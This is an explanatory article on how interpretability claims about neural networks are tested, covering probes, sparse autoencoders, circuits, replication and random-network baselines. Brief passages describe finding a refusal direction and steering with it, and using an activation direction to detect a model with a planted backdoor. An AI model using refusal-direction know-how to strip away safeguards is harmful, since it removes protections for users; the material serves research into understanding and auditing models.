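# Validating interpretability claims through independent external benchmarks

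## What an interpretability claim is and what would test it

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies what happens inside a neural network, whereas ordinary testing examines only its outputs. A neural network is a long chain of arithmetic whose constants, called weights, are set by training on data. Programmers design the training but do not write the weights, and they have no list of what each part of the finished network does. Most current work studies language models, the networks behind assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude. Much of it is called mechanistic interpretability, which tries to describe the internal computation that produces a given behaviour. Safety is one motive for this work. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, that tests of outputs can confirm that a model has a capability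 but cannot verify that it lacks one, and that outputs may not reveal an intention to deceive.

An interpretability claim is a statement about what part of a network represents or does, or about how well a method finds this out. Two examples are "this layer encodes whether a sentence is true" and "our technique finds the parts of a model responsible for arithmetic". Judging either claim requires some familiarity with the tools.

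### The objects and the tools

A language model breaks text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each layer, it computes a vector for each token, called an *activation*. This vector is an ordered list of numbers, often thousands of them. The twelfth-layer activation for the word "bank", for instance, will differ between a sentence about rivers and a sentence about loans.

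Researchers first tried to interpret the individual entries of these vectors, called neurons, but found that one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers now study *directions* instead. A direction v is a vector with as many entries as the activation h, and the dot product v · h measures how far the activation points along it. To get a direction for refusal, Arditi and colleagues (2024) subtracted the average activation over requests the model grants from the average over requests it refuses. The idea that concepts correspond to directions is a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues regard it as an approximation that holds in some settings, and they list counterexamples.

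A *probe* is a small classifier trained on activations to detect a property, such as whether a film review is positive or negative. The simplest kind uses a direction w and a constant b, fitted so that w · h + b is above zero when the activation h comes from a positive review and below zero when it comes from a negative one. If the probe then sorts new reviews correctly, the layer that produced the activations carries information about sentiment.

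Probes need labels, so they find only what their makers went looking for. A *sparse autoencoder* (SAE) does without labels. It is a second network, trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions from a large learned stock:

h ≈ z₁d₁ + z₂d₂ + z₃d₃ + …, with nearly all the z's at zero.

Training reduces the squared error of this reconstruction plus a penalty, λ(|z₁| + |z₂| + …), which keeps most of the coefficients at zero. Each learned unit is called a *latent*. After training, researchers read the passages on which a latent is most active and guess at a name for it. For example, they might give the name "bridges" to a latent that responds to Tower Bridge, the Golden Gate and the Rialto.

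A *circuit* is a subset of a network's components and connections that researchers claim carries out a task. One well-known circuit completes repeated patterns, so that given A B C A B, the model predicts C. In a small model, two attention heads, components that move information between tokens, do this together. The first adds to each token's representation the identity of the token before it, so the representation of C records that B came before it. The second, at the final B, uses this record to retrieve C. Researchers call a proposed circuit faithful to the extent that the network still does the task when they disable everything else.

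*Patching* is the usual way to find out which components matter. The researcher replaces an activation from one run of the model with the corresponding activation from another and observes how the output changes. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) uses the prompts "the capital of France is" and "the capital of Italy is". If copying one component's activation from the second run into the first moves the answer from "Paris" towards "Rome", that component carries something that differs between the prompts. The swap shows nothing about what the prompts have in common, such as that the answer is a city.

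*Steering* changes a model's behaviour by adding a multiple of a direction v to its activations h as it runs, which gives h + αv. Adding the refusal direction with a positive α makes a chatbot start refusing harmless requests.

### Three kinds of claim

The most basic interpretability claim is that a certain model contains a certain structure, such as a direction for refusal or a circuit for completing patterns. How much evidence the claim needs depends on its wording. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) uses refusal as an example. If a probe predicts from one layer whether the model will refuse, that supports the claim that refusal is decodable at that layer. It does not show that the layer computes refusal, since earlier layers may encode some other concept that affects both the activations and the refusal. If editing the activations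 changes the rate of refusal, a researcher can fairly say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions tested. Calling it *the* refusal mechanism, or expecting it to hold up against new jailbreaks (prompts designed to get past a model's refusals), requires more evidence. Similarly, if disabling a circuit changes the model's behaviour on a set of prompts, other parts of the network could still be capable of producing the same behaviour. Joshi and colleagues observe that papers often report correlations in causal terms.

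A claim about a method, such as "our algorithm finds circuits", is broader than a claim about one model, such as "this circuit completes patterns", because it covers every model on which someone might run the algorithm. A single success, on a case that the algorithm's inventors picked, is little evidence that it works on other models. Sharkey and colleagues therefore treat validating methods as a separate problem from validating single hypotheses. Validating a method requires a collection of cases, preferably with the right explanation known in advance, and a count of how often the method finds that explanation.

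Other claims are that a method is useful for a practical task, such as catching a deceptive model or repairing a faulty classifier. Testing such a claim requires comparing the method with the alternatives available to the user. Sharkey and colleagues call for comparing interpretability tools with relevant baselines on real tasks that aren't cherry-picked, and in January 2025 they judged such evaluations to be relatively uncommon. *Pando* (2026), a benchmark of models trained to follow a known decision rule, scores a tool by how much it improves predictions of the model's behaviour on new inputs over methods that use only inputs and outputs.

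Success on one of these claims does not carry over to the others. Barez and colleagues describe how MacDiarmid and colleagues (2024) used a single direction in the activations of a model with a planted backdoor to separate prompts that triggered the backdoor from ordinary ones. This worked almost perfectly and required no account of how the backdoor worked. Karvonen and colleagues (2026), also in the survey, tested tools that turn activations into written descriptions. AI agents equipped with these tools predicted a model's behaviour in altered situations no better than agents that had only read the transcripts.

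### The missing answer key

Researchers can measure an image classifier's accuracy against labelled photographs. Some labels will be wrong, but anyone can check them by looking at the photographs. The inside of a network usually has no such labels. Nobody knows, independently of interpretability methods, what a given latent stands for, and Joshi and colleagues say that interpretability "lacks true concept labels". The exceptions are networks that researchers have built or trained to contain a known mechanism or behaviour, but it is uncertain how closely ordinary models resemble them.

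Researchers therefore check the consequences of an interpretability claim. Sharkey and colleagues suggest that a correct account of a component should predict when the component will be active on new inputs, explain the network's odd failures, or let someone replace the component with a handmade substitute. These are good tests, but a false account can pass many of them too, and Sharkey and colleagues complain that "conflating hypotheses with conclusions has regrettably been commonplace" in the field.

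*Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (Lee, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives an imaginary case that shows how this happens. A model translates "The doctor lost a stethoscope" into Spanish, which requires a gender, and writes the masculine *el doctor*. An investigator finds a neuron that causes the masculine form. In the toy training data, every doctor is a man and every man is a doctor. The neuron is active on all of these sentences, so "doctor" and "male" fit it equally well. On the first reading, the model infers gender from profession, which is a bias. On the second, it only registers a gender it has already picked up elsewhere. More examples of the same kind can't distinguish the two readings, but sentences about male nurses and female doctors would.

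The same thing has happened in practice, even with very small networks. Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks on group operations, which are mathematical rules for combining two things into a third (two successive shuffles of a deck make another shuffle), and worked out the algorithm the networks had learned. Stander and colleagues (2024) studied the same behaviour and arrived at a conflicting algorithm. Both papers went through peer review. Wu and colleagues (2025) then showed that each was partly right. In *Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable*, Lan, Oozeer and colleagues (2026) attribute the conflict to differences in experimental method that made the two results incomparable. Barez and colleagues conclude more generally that several explanations can fit all the available observations and that the best current one should count as provisional. That seems right, and it applies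 even more to a large language model, because nobody can test one nearly as exhaustively.

Patching results also depend on the choice of metric. Lan and colleagues note that researchers can score the effect in logits (the raw numbers a model assigns to each possible next token) or in probabilities, and that switching between them can reverse the ranking of which components matter. The choice of the second prompt can also change the outcome. Researchers who have an answer key will eventually discover that a metric is bad, but without one the choice tends to stand, and it is usually made by the people whose claim is being tested.

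### Four questions about independence

Some vocabulary for the ways in which a test can be more or less independent of the claimant:

- An *in-house result* is one that the team making the claim computed itself, on models, data and metrics that it chose or trained.
- An *external benchmark* is a fixed set of tasks, models and scoring rules built by people other than those whose method is under test.
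- An *independent replication* is a repeat of an experiment by people outside the original team, on the same model or a different one.
- *Transfer* is the question of whether a finding or tool still works on data, tasks, models or training runs other than those it was developed on.

In-house results are legitimate. Nearly every finding starts as one, and the inventors of a method generally know best how to run it. A team can also test whether its own finding transfers to new data without involving outsiders. Lee and colleagues cite a case in which a "refusal" feature found on chat-formatted text did not carry over when the same model received ordinary web text.

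Results are often partly internal and partly external. A team may run its own method on someone else's benchmark, with the answers openly available, and report the score as external. Readers learn more about any result by asking who ran the test, whose models it used, whose data and metric it used, and whether the answers were hidden from those being tested.

In an invented example, a team announces a probe that detects urgency. The team wrote 2,000 messages to a customer-service chatbot, half of them urgent, and trained the probe on activations from one layer of its own model. The probe is right on 97% of the messages held out of training. The answers to all four questions are in-house. The 97% could result from a programming error or a lucky split of the data. The team's urgent messages could also be full of exclamation marks, and the probe could be detecting those instead of urgency.

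If an outside group reruns the team's code on the same model and messages and also gets 96%, a mistake in the original run is unlikely. But the messages still contain the exclamation marks, so an exact repeat will reproduce their effect.

So the group collects its own messages, some urgent but very polite ("I'm sorry to trouble you, but I smell gas") and others excited but trivial. It also chooses a stricter metric, the share of urgent messages the probe catches while falsely flagging at most 1% of calm ones. Accuracy drops to 84%, and the probe catches 60% of the urgent messages under the stricter metric. These lower scores support the claim better than the earlier results did, because punctuation alone could not have produced them.

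Next the group turns to models from other developers. It has to train a new probe on each model by the same recipe, because the original probe's direction has no fixed meaning in another network, whose activations may also have a different length. If this works on three models out of four, the result gives the first real support to a different claim, that the recipe finds urgency in language models, but it does not strengthen the original claim about the original model.

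By now the team has seen the group's messages and may have adjusted its probe to fit them, perhaps unintentionally. The group can address this with a private test set, which is a set of items that a benchmark's keepers withhold. It writes new messages, keeps them and their labels private, and lets the team submit one final probe, which scores 82%. Readers can treat this score as a fair estimate of how well the probe will do on messages of this kind from people the team has never met.

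All this evidence still supports only the claim that urgency is decodable from the layer. To claim that the chatbot *uses* this information when it replies, the team would need to patch the activations and see whether the replies change, and the same four questions would have to be answered again for that experiment. A company that wants to sort its mail would need another test, which compares the probe with simply asking the chatbot whether the message is urgent.

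## Why results shrink when they leave the team that found them

The invented urgency probe fell from 97% to 84% when an outside group wrote the test messages, even though nobody had cheated. Such drops are also common outside interpretability. *Automated reproducibility assessments in the social and behavioral sciences* (2026) notes that social science replications that collect new data have repeatedly found weaker effects than the original studies. Several causes can produce such a drop, and more than one may contribute to the same result.

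### Picking the best of many

A team that builds a probe has to choose a layer, a prompt format and a training recipe. It usually tries many combinations and reports the best. Suppose it tries ten settings that are in fact equally good, each with a true accuracy of 0.80. Each measured score misses 0.80 by chance, with a standard deviation of 0.02, which is roughly what a test set of 400 items gives. The largest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution lies, on average, 1.54 standard deviations above the mean. The expected best score is therefore

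0.80 + 1.54 × 0.02 ≈ 0.83.

On fresh data, the winning setting's expected score is 0.80 again, because the extra three points were luck. With a hundred settings, the multiplier is about 2.5, and the expected best score on the original data rises to 0.85.

Real settings are rarely all equal, so part of the best setting's lead usually remains on fresh data. If the true scores also vary with a standard deviation of 0.02, the expected best score is about 0.84, and the same setting is expected to score about 0.82 on fresh data. Testing every setting on the same items also reduces the inflation, because an unusually easy test set raises all the scores together.

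Jeon, Cho and Suh (2026), in *Controlled Evaluation of EEG Foundation Models*, measured the effect of choosing which result to report by its test score, using networks trained on recordings of the brain's electrical activity. They fitted a probe at each of several stages of a network and compared two ways of choosing which stage to report: taking the highest test score, or choosing on separate validation data and then scoring that stage once on the test data. Choosing on the test data raised the reported peak by 0.034 on average over 36 comparisons, and by 0.191 in the worst case. In 9 of the 36, it reversed the comparison between the best stage and the network's final one.

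The inflation can also be negligible. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports probes for three concepts in three language models, scored by AUROC, the chance that a probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one (0.5 is guessing). Choosing the best direction on one held-out split and reporting its score on another barely changed the results. The layer used in the study scored within 0.006 AUROC of the best layer in every case. Many layers did about equally well and the measurements were precise, so selecting the highest score gained little from chance.

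A team can avoid this problem without outside help. *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) describes choosing among 32 layers by cross-validation on the training data alone, so the choice could not favour the evaluation sets. Choices that nobody counts are harder to guard against. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) restates the "garden of forking paths" argument from statistics, which is that a researcher who runs only one test can still mislead if the data suggested which test to run.

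The same arithmetic applies to yes-or-no findings. In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. A standard analysis did not correct for the number of brain regions tested, so it found regions that predicted the emotions in the pictures. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that interpretability has similar false positives, though correcting for multiple comparisons removes only the ones that are easy to catch.

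### Test data from the same source

Holding out part of a dataset doesn't protect against a quirk that runs through all of it, such as the exclamation marks in the urgency messages. In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) found such a quirk while testing SAE probes, which are trained on an SAE's latents instead of the raw activations. In one of their 113 datasets, the task is to distinguish ChatGPT's text from human text. A single latent did this with an AUROC of 0.82, although it responds mainly to full stops and other punctuation. The AI texts more often ended in a full stop and the human texts in a space, and the probes read the activation at the last token. A random split puts this quirk in both the training and test data, so the held-out score looks fine.

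A change of language can have the same effect. Another latent detected the phrase "living room" in English sentences with an AUROC of 0.99. When Kantamneni and colleagues translated the test sentences into French, the AUROC fell to 0.64, and the latent did not activate on the French phrase at all.

Many interpretability datasets are made by a program that fills the gaps in a few dozen stock sentences, called templates. A random split puts the same templates in both the training and test sets. How much this matters depends on whether the template predicts the label. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* (2026) reports that random splitting raised the AUROC by at most 0.011 in a design where both classes of prompt used the same set of contexts, so recognising a context did little to help the probe. The full stops did much more damage because they were associated with one class.

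### Metrics designed alongside the method

A team with a new method often has to devise its scoring too, because no standard exists. It develops both at the same time and tends to keep the scoring that shows what it believes the method does. The choice of comparison matters as much as the formula. Bricken and colleagues (2024) at Anthropic reported that SAE probes slightly outperformed ordinary ones. To summarise a long text, they took the maximum over all tokens of each latent for the SAE probes, and of each entry in the activation vector for the ordinary probes. This was not an even comparison, because a maximum means much less for a single entry than for a latent, which is supposed to stand for one concept.

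Kantamneni and colleagues tried to repeat the result. When both kinds of probe used only the last token, SAE probes won on 2.2% of datasets. This rose to 19.6% when the SAE probes used maxima across tokens and the ordinary probes still used only the last token. The researchers then let the ordinary probes learn how to weight tokens, and used validation data to choose the better strategy for each kind of probe. The SAE probes' share of wins fell to 8.7%. The original result may still be correct for the one dataset behind it, which the researchers could not obtain.

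Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how much such choices affect the results of circuit-finding. The study tested GPT-2 small on completing sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to" with the right name. Mahale fixed the analysis plan in advance and ran 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published implementations. Fewer than half produced a circuit that met the threshold. A fixed rule turned each of these circuits into a statement about which layers contain the mechanism and how many components take part. Two combinations picked at random disagreed 73.2% of the time. The most common statement, at 41%, placed the mechanism in early layers, and the next, at 28%, placed it in late ones.

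Fixing the metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, more than fixing any other choice did. Whether there was a circuit to report also depended largely on the metric. Of 3,960 combinations, 3,083 yielded no circuit under the sufficiency metric but only 13 yielded none under comprehensiveness, so a team that happened to adopt comprehensiveness would almost always have a finding. These numbers come from one model and one task, and much of the disagreement was about the size of the circuit. With size held fixed and left out of the statement, the disagreement was 27.1%.

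Checking a finding with a second metric is an easy precaution. Trott (2025) did this in *Toward a Theory of Generalizability in LLM Mechanistic Interpretability Research* for attention heads that attend to the previous token. The findings about when these heads develop during training held up under the second metric, but the findings about where they are in the network did not.

### Examples that look clear

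*An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021) is the best-known warning about naming a neuron or latent from the texts that activate it most. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues ran BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018, on 624,712 sentences from four datasets. They then read the ten sentences that most activated each neuron in a random sample.

In text from Quora, the sentences that most activated neuron 221 were questions about what various songs mean. In Wikipedia passages, they began with dates and described historical events, and in novels, they described people pulling things out of briefcases and pockets. Any one of these lists would have supported a confident label, but the three labels would have been unrelated.

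Neuron 221 was not unusual, since each neuron showed 2.5 different patterns on average across the four datasets. Two annotators judged each list without knowing whether it held top sentences or random ones. Both saw a pattern in 80% of the lists for neurons and 14% of the lists of random sentences. But they also saw one in 82% of the lists for randomly chosen directions. Finding a clear pattern in the top ten sentences is therefore very weak evidence that BERT uses a neuron for that concept.

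Bolukbasi and colleagues give three explanations. BERT places similar sentences near each other, so the far end of almost any direction lands in a cluster of sentences with something in common. Each dataset occupies its own region of the space, so changing the dataset changes which cluster lies at the far end. People also see patterns readily, some much more readily than others.

The paper also found that some directions in BERT keep a meaning across datasets. For each pair of a neuron and a word, it checked whether the word became steadily more or less frequent as the neuron's activation rose. This happened for 23% to 30% of pairs within single datasets. Only 1.9% of pairs showed it in all four datasets at once, but that is still far more than chance would produce.

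Testing on several datasets is the obvious remedy. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that its results may escape the illusion because it studies neurons that are each tied to a specific next token and uses deliberately mixed text. It concedes that a neuron could still mislead if its strongest activations all came from one kind of text. Automatic labelling has not solved the problem. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that picked out Italian items with an AUROC of 0.989, but its machine-written label was "names of researchers and scientific authors".

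### Unstable estimates

Sometimes the original result was just one of a wide range of results the method could have produced. Circuit-finding is a good example because one popular method, EAP-IG (edge attribution patching with integrated gradients), involves several layers of estimation.

Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 connections, or edges, between its components. Patching them one at a time would take a separate run of the model for every edge and every example. Edge attribution patching estimates the effects instead:

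effect of an edge ≈ (difference in its activation between two inputs) × (slope of the output with respect to that activation).

The slope at a single point can be misleading, so the integrated-gradients version averages the slopes at several points between the two inputs. The method then averages each edge's score over a dataset and keeps the highest-scoring edges as the circuit.

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much the resulting circuit depends on the data. They ran the tests on GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama 3.2 with about a billion parameters, using three standard tasks: the name-completion task, making a verb agree with its subject, and completing a span of years with a later year. They drew 100 new datasets from each original by sampling with replacement and ran the whole procedure on each. They also tried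 new data of the same type and, for two of the tasks, paraphrased prompts. Overlap in the table is the number of edges two circuits share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Circuit error is the share of inputs on which the circuit alone gives a different answer from the full model.

| What varied | Mean overlap | Mean circuit error |
|---|---|---|
| Resampled original data | 0.561 | 0.440 |
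| New data of the same type | 0.790 | 0.300 |
| Paraphrased prompts | 0.799 | 0.150 |

Two circuits of 100 edges each with an overlap of 0.56 share 72 edges. Some of the variation comes from the network itself. Even with exact patching on GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of an edge's effect across inputs was about half the mean effect. With edge attribution patching, it often exceeded the mean.

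The settings also affected which circuit was found. On the years task in one Llama model, two configurations produced circuits with nearly equal errors, 0.20 and 0.19, but an overlap of just 0.086, so comparing the errors alone would not have shown that the circuits were different.

Some of these low overlaps may reflect poor circuits more than unstable ones. On the name task, that model's circuits had between 3 and 12 edges and disagreed with the full model on at least 69% of inputs. Replacing one edge in a six-edge circuit lowers the overlap to 0.71. Méloux and colleagues also point out that their measure counts all edges equally and could miss a stable core. They tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if its mean overlap exceeds 0.8 over at least 100 resamples. Sparse autoencoders raise similar worries, since separate training runs learn partly different latents and some of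 their metrics change with the random seed.

### Shrinkage, error and misconduct

Any of these causes can shrink a result even if nobody made a mistake. To check for mistakes, an outside group can start by rerunning the original code on the original data, as in the urgency example.

If rerunning a study does not reproduce its reported number, there is probably an error, though the error may not have made the result look better. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) describes an automated check of interpretability studies written by AI agents. In one study, a reported correlation of 0.66 came out as 0.72 in all three reruns. In another, the study's own results contradicted its claim, because removing the proposed circuit did only 0.73 times as much damage as removing random parts.

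Some errors produce the same results each time the code is rerun. Jeon and colleagues gave their brain-recording model 64 filters meant to pass frequencies from 2 to 100 hertz. Because a formula divided by the sampling rate one time too many, every filter passed only frequencies below 1 hertz, which removed most of the signal that matters for detecting imagined movement. The faulty filters still raised the team's probe score from 0.538 to 0.715, so the team kept them. Rerunning the code would have confirmed the improvement. The team found the fault by examining the filters directly, and reported it.

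The size of a drop is weak evidence of misconduct, which depends on what the team knew and concealed. A team that tries ten settings and hides nine of them reports the same score of 0.83 as a team that discloses all ten, but only disclosure lets readers discount the score.

New data can't fix every fault. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* distinguishes noisy estimates from three other problems: no explanation of the permitted kind fits well, several incompatible explanations fit equally well, or the study measures a different quantity from the one the claim is about. Joshi and colleagues blame the third problem for many methods that work in the laboratory but fail in use.

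### When the outside test is at fault

An outside test can also fail when the original claim is true. The simplest reason is too little data. *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?* gives a formula for the number of texts needed to test a probe. If the best achievable AUROC is 0.55, a test needs about 820 texts for an 80% chance of detecting the effect, with a 5% false-alarm rate. An outside team that tests 100 texts and finds no effect has learned very little, and the paper recommends reporting such a result as underpowered.

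The outside team may also lack the original model and tools. In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic reported that Claude 3.5 Haiku plans its rhymes. Given the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it," the model had features for "rabbit" active at the line break, before it wrote the second line. Suppressing the planned word there and injecting another changed the ending, while doing the same at other positions had no effect. Jacopin (2026), in *Planning or Improvisation?*, tested this on four open models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters. In those models, intervening at the line break did not change the rhyme. The intervention again worked at only one position, but it was at or next to the end of the prompt, just before the rhyme word.

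Several things could explain the difference. Jacopin estimates that the models tested are 100 to 1,000 times smaller than Claude 3.5 Haiku, and they rhymed only when the prompt included other lines of verse. The tools for finding features were much coarser, and the search targeted features that make the model write a word, so it could have missed features involved in planning one. Anthropic had not published how strongly it steered, so Jacopin had to try eight strengths, and the best one varied from 1 to 25 between set-ups.

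One further experiment makes the tools a less likely explanation. Jacopin replaced all the model's activations at the line break with those from a nearly identical poem that rhymed differently, a method that requires no feature-finding. The rhyme changed in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without the replacement. This is fairly good evidence that these small models do not keep a rhyme plan at the line break, but little evidence about Claude. Jacopin calls the result "a boundary condition rather than a refutation". Hanna and Ameisen (2026), whom Jacopin cites, did find rhyme planning in open Qwen3 models and argue that it emerges with scale.

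## Comparison with random networks and simple baselines

Testing a finding on new models takes a lot of work, as Jacopin's rhyme experiments show. Running the same method on a null model, which contains nothing to find, takes much less work. If a score measures what a network has learned, it should drop when the network has learned nothing. Researchers can also keep the network and change the method, to see whether a simpler or older technique (a baseline) scores just as well. Anyone with the original code and data can run either check.

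### Random weights and random labels

*Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Adebayo et al., 2018) made the check well known. A saliency map highlights the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's answer. Adebayo and colleagues replaced a trained classifier's weights with random ones, layer by layer, and drew the maps again. The maps from some popular methods hardly changed even though the classifier could no longer recognise anything, so those maps did not show what the classifier had learned.

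Probes raise a further worry, because a probe is itself a trained classifier. It may learn the task on its own from activations that do little more than identify the word. Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed *control tasks* to measure this. Suppose a probe learns to label words as nouns, verbs and so on. For the control task, the researcher gives every word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it fixed, so "dog" might always count as a verb and "ran" always as a preposition. The network cannot have learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right must have memorised them. The difference between the two scores is the probe's selectivity:

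selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task.

In an invented example, a linear probe scores 95% on real parts of speech and 70% on randomly assigned ones, for a selectivity of 25 points. A larger probe scores 96% and 92%, for a selectivity of 4 points. The larger probe is slightly more accurate, but its 96% is little evidence about the network because the probe can memorise almost any labels.

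### A significance test

Control tasks scramble the labels and leave the network alone. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a test that scrambles the network. The researcher runs the whole method on the trained network, then on B copies with random weights, and computes

p = (1 + number of random copies that score at least as high) / (B + 1).

If 3 of 100 random copies match the trained network, p is 4/101, or about 0.04. Twenty copies can be enough to reach the usual threshold of 0.05, since the smallest possible p is then 1/21.

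The paper applies the test to probes for sentiment in BERT, using 1,000 sentences from film reviews and 100 random copies of the model. Probes on every layer of the trained model did far better than guessing, but none did significantly better than probes on the random copies. Probes can work on a random network because it still turns the same word into similar vectors each time, so they can learn that "awful" is bad and "wonderful" is good. The trained model's lead grew in the later layers, and a larger sample might have confirmed it.

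On parts of speech, only BERT's middle layers beat the random copies. The other layers also contain grammatical information, but much of it was already in the embeddings, the vectors that a model looks up for each token before the first layer. If we compared the layers with guessing instead, we would credit them with information that the embeddings already contained.

A third experiment revisited a finding by Gurnee and Tegmark (2024) that probes can predict the latitude and longitude of places from a model's activations. In Pythia-160m, a small open language model, probes on the embeddings alone already explained about 45% of the variation in location. Random layers on top of the same embeddings reduced this to about 38% by the last layer. The trained layers did better than the random ones, and by the last layer the difference was large compared with the spread among the random copies. So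 the trained layers do contribute, but a probe score from a late layer greatly overstates how much.

The random copies in this experiment kept the trained embeddings, so it could measure what the layers add. Randomising the embeddings too would have tested whether training mattered at all. Researchers can also randomise a single block of layers or compare the model with one of its earlier training checkpoints. The paper asks them to report which null model they used, and it exempts exploratory work, which is meant to produce hypotheses rather than test them.

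### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

SAEs have no labels to memorise, which may make them seem safer than probes. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs on ordinary Pythia models, with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on three randomised versions. The first had all its weights redrawn at random, with the same mean and spread as the trained weights. The second kept the trained embeddings and redrew the rest. The third used Pythia's weights from before training. As a control, they also fed the trained model fresh random noise in place of each token's embedding, so that a repeated token got a different input each time.

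Heap and colleagues scored 100 latents from each SAE using *automated interpretability*. In this method, a language model reads the passages on which a latent is most active and writes a description of the latent. It then receives passages with certain tokens marked and uses the description to judge whether those tokens activated the latent. They computed the AUROC from these judgments.

In the largest model, the scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped, while the control scored close to chance. The SAEs' reconstruction measures were also often similar. The gap in interpretability scores was wider in the smallest models, which agrees with the finding by Bricken and colleagues (2023) at Anthropic that automated interpretability separated trained from random single-layer transformers. Karvonen and colleagues (2024) likewise found that SAEs extracted much more structure from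 trained chess-playing models than from random ones. The metric can therefore distinguish trained from random models in some settings, but evidently not in all.

The control suggests what the random networks have in common with the trained ones, which is that a given word always enters the network as the same vector. Some simple algebra shows how structure in the input can survive random weights. If a vector x is a sparse sum of directions, multiplying it by a matrix W gives

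Wx = z₁(Wd₁) + z₂(Wd₂) + z₃(Wd₃) + …

Multiplying sparse data by a random matrix changes the directions but not the coefficients, most of which are still zero, so there is still sparse structure for an SAE to find. Real networks do more than multiply matrices, and Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks only preserve sparse structure or also create some.

In the untrained version of Pythia, one latent responded to the word "trainers" and another to "papers". Such latents score well because they are easy to describe. A latent that responds to an idea across many different wordings does not score higher for doing so.

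Heap and colleagues themselves defend SAEs by arguing that average scores can match even when the individual latents are very different. They measured how widely each latent's activity was spread over different tokens, and found that the spread grew in later layers of the trained models but stayed low in the randomised ones. When a latent in a randomised model did respond to many different tokens, its description usually fitted badly. Only the trained models had latents that were both broad and well described. So SAEs find something in a trained model that they don't find in a random one, but the average interpretability score doesn't reflect it.

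### Sparse autoencoders with frozen parts

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, kept the trained language model and put the randomness in the SAE. An SAE has an encoder, which computes the coefficients and so decides when each latent is active, and a decoder, which holds the directions. The team trained ordinary SAEs and three restricted versions:

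- With a *frozen decoder*, the directions keep their random starting values.
- With a *frozen encoder*, the weights that determine what each latent responds to stay random, and training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.
- With a *soft-frozen decoder*, each direction can move, but its cosine similarity to its random starting value must stay at 0.8 or above (1 means the same direction, 0 a perpendicular one).

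Most of the experiments used a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, an open model from Google, and SAEs with 73,728 latents. The table gives results for one common SAE design with about 160 latents active at a time, averaged over three training runs. Explained variance is the share of variation in the activations that the SAE reproduces. The probing columns give the accuracy of a classifier that sorts texts by properties such as sentiment or programming language, using only the best one or five latents. Guessing would give an accuracy of 0.50. Causal editing tests whether swapping latent values can change one fact in the model's output, such as moving Paris to Japan, without changing others, such as that Parisians speak French. The score averages success at changing the intended fact and at preserving the others.

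| SAE version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

On automated interpretability, the soft-frozen version scored 0.88 and the fully trained one 0.90.

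Korznikov and colleagues overstate their results when they say that their baselines match trained SAEs. They compare the trained SAE with whichever restricted version did best on each measure, and no single version did well on all of them. Across 30 comparisons covering two SAE designs and three layers in two models, the trained SAEs were significantly better in all 30 on explained variance, in 21 on single-latent probing and in 20 on causal editing. Training does improve scores on these metrics, but some of the margins are uncomfortably small. The best latent of the trained SAE beats guessing by 22 points, compared with 19 for the best latent of an SAE with random directions. With tens of thousands of latents to choose from, a few will correlate with almost any concept by chance.

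One objection is that the partly frozen versions still learn a lot. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can have a component of length 0.6 at right angles to it (0.8² + 0.6² = 1), and training can choose that component freely. The soft-frozen version also has a fully trained encoder. Automated interpretability depends on when a latent is active, which the encoder determines, so the score of 0.88 is weak evidence that the metric gives random directions high scores. The frozen-encoder version is a cleaner test, and only about 30% of its latents scored above 0.7.

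The team also tried a tighter limit, a cosine similarity of 0.95, which shrinks the free component to 0.31. Single-latent probing still fell only from 0.659 to 0.637, and causal editing from 0.728 to 0.681. They also found that ordinary training moves the directions surprisingly little at first. After 5% of training, one SAE already explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its directions were still close to their random starting values.

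The restricted versions also show that some metrics leave little room for improvement. In Llama 3 8B, one SAE with a frozen decoder failed completely, explaining none of the variance and reaching a probing accuracy of exactly 0.50. It still scored 0.485 on causal editing, compared with 0.527 for the fully trained SAE. This is probably because the score averages whether an edit changes the intended fact and whether it leaves the others alone, so an edit that does nothing earns about half marks. Without this comparison, a reader could easily mistake 0.527 for a moderate success.

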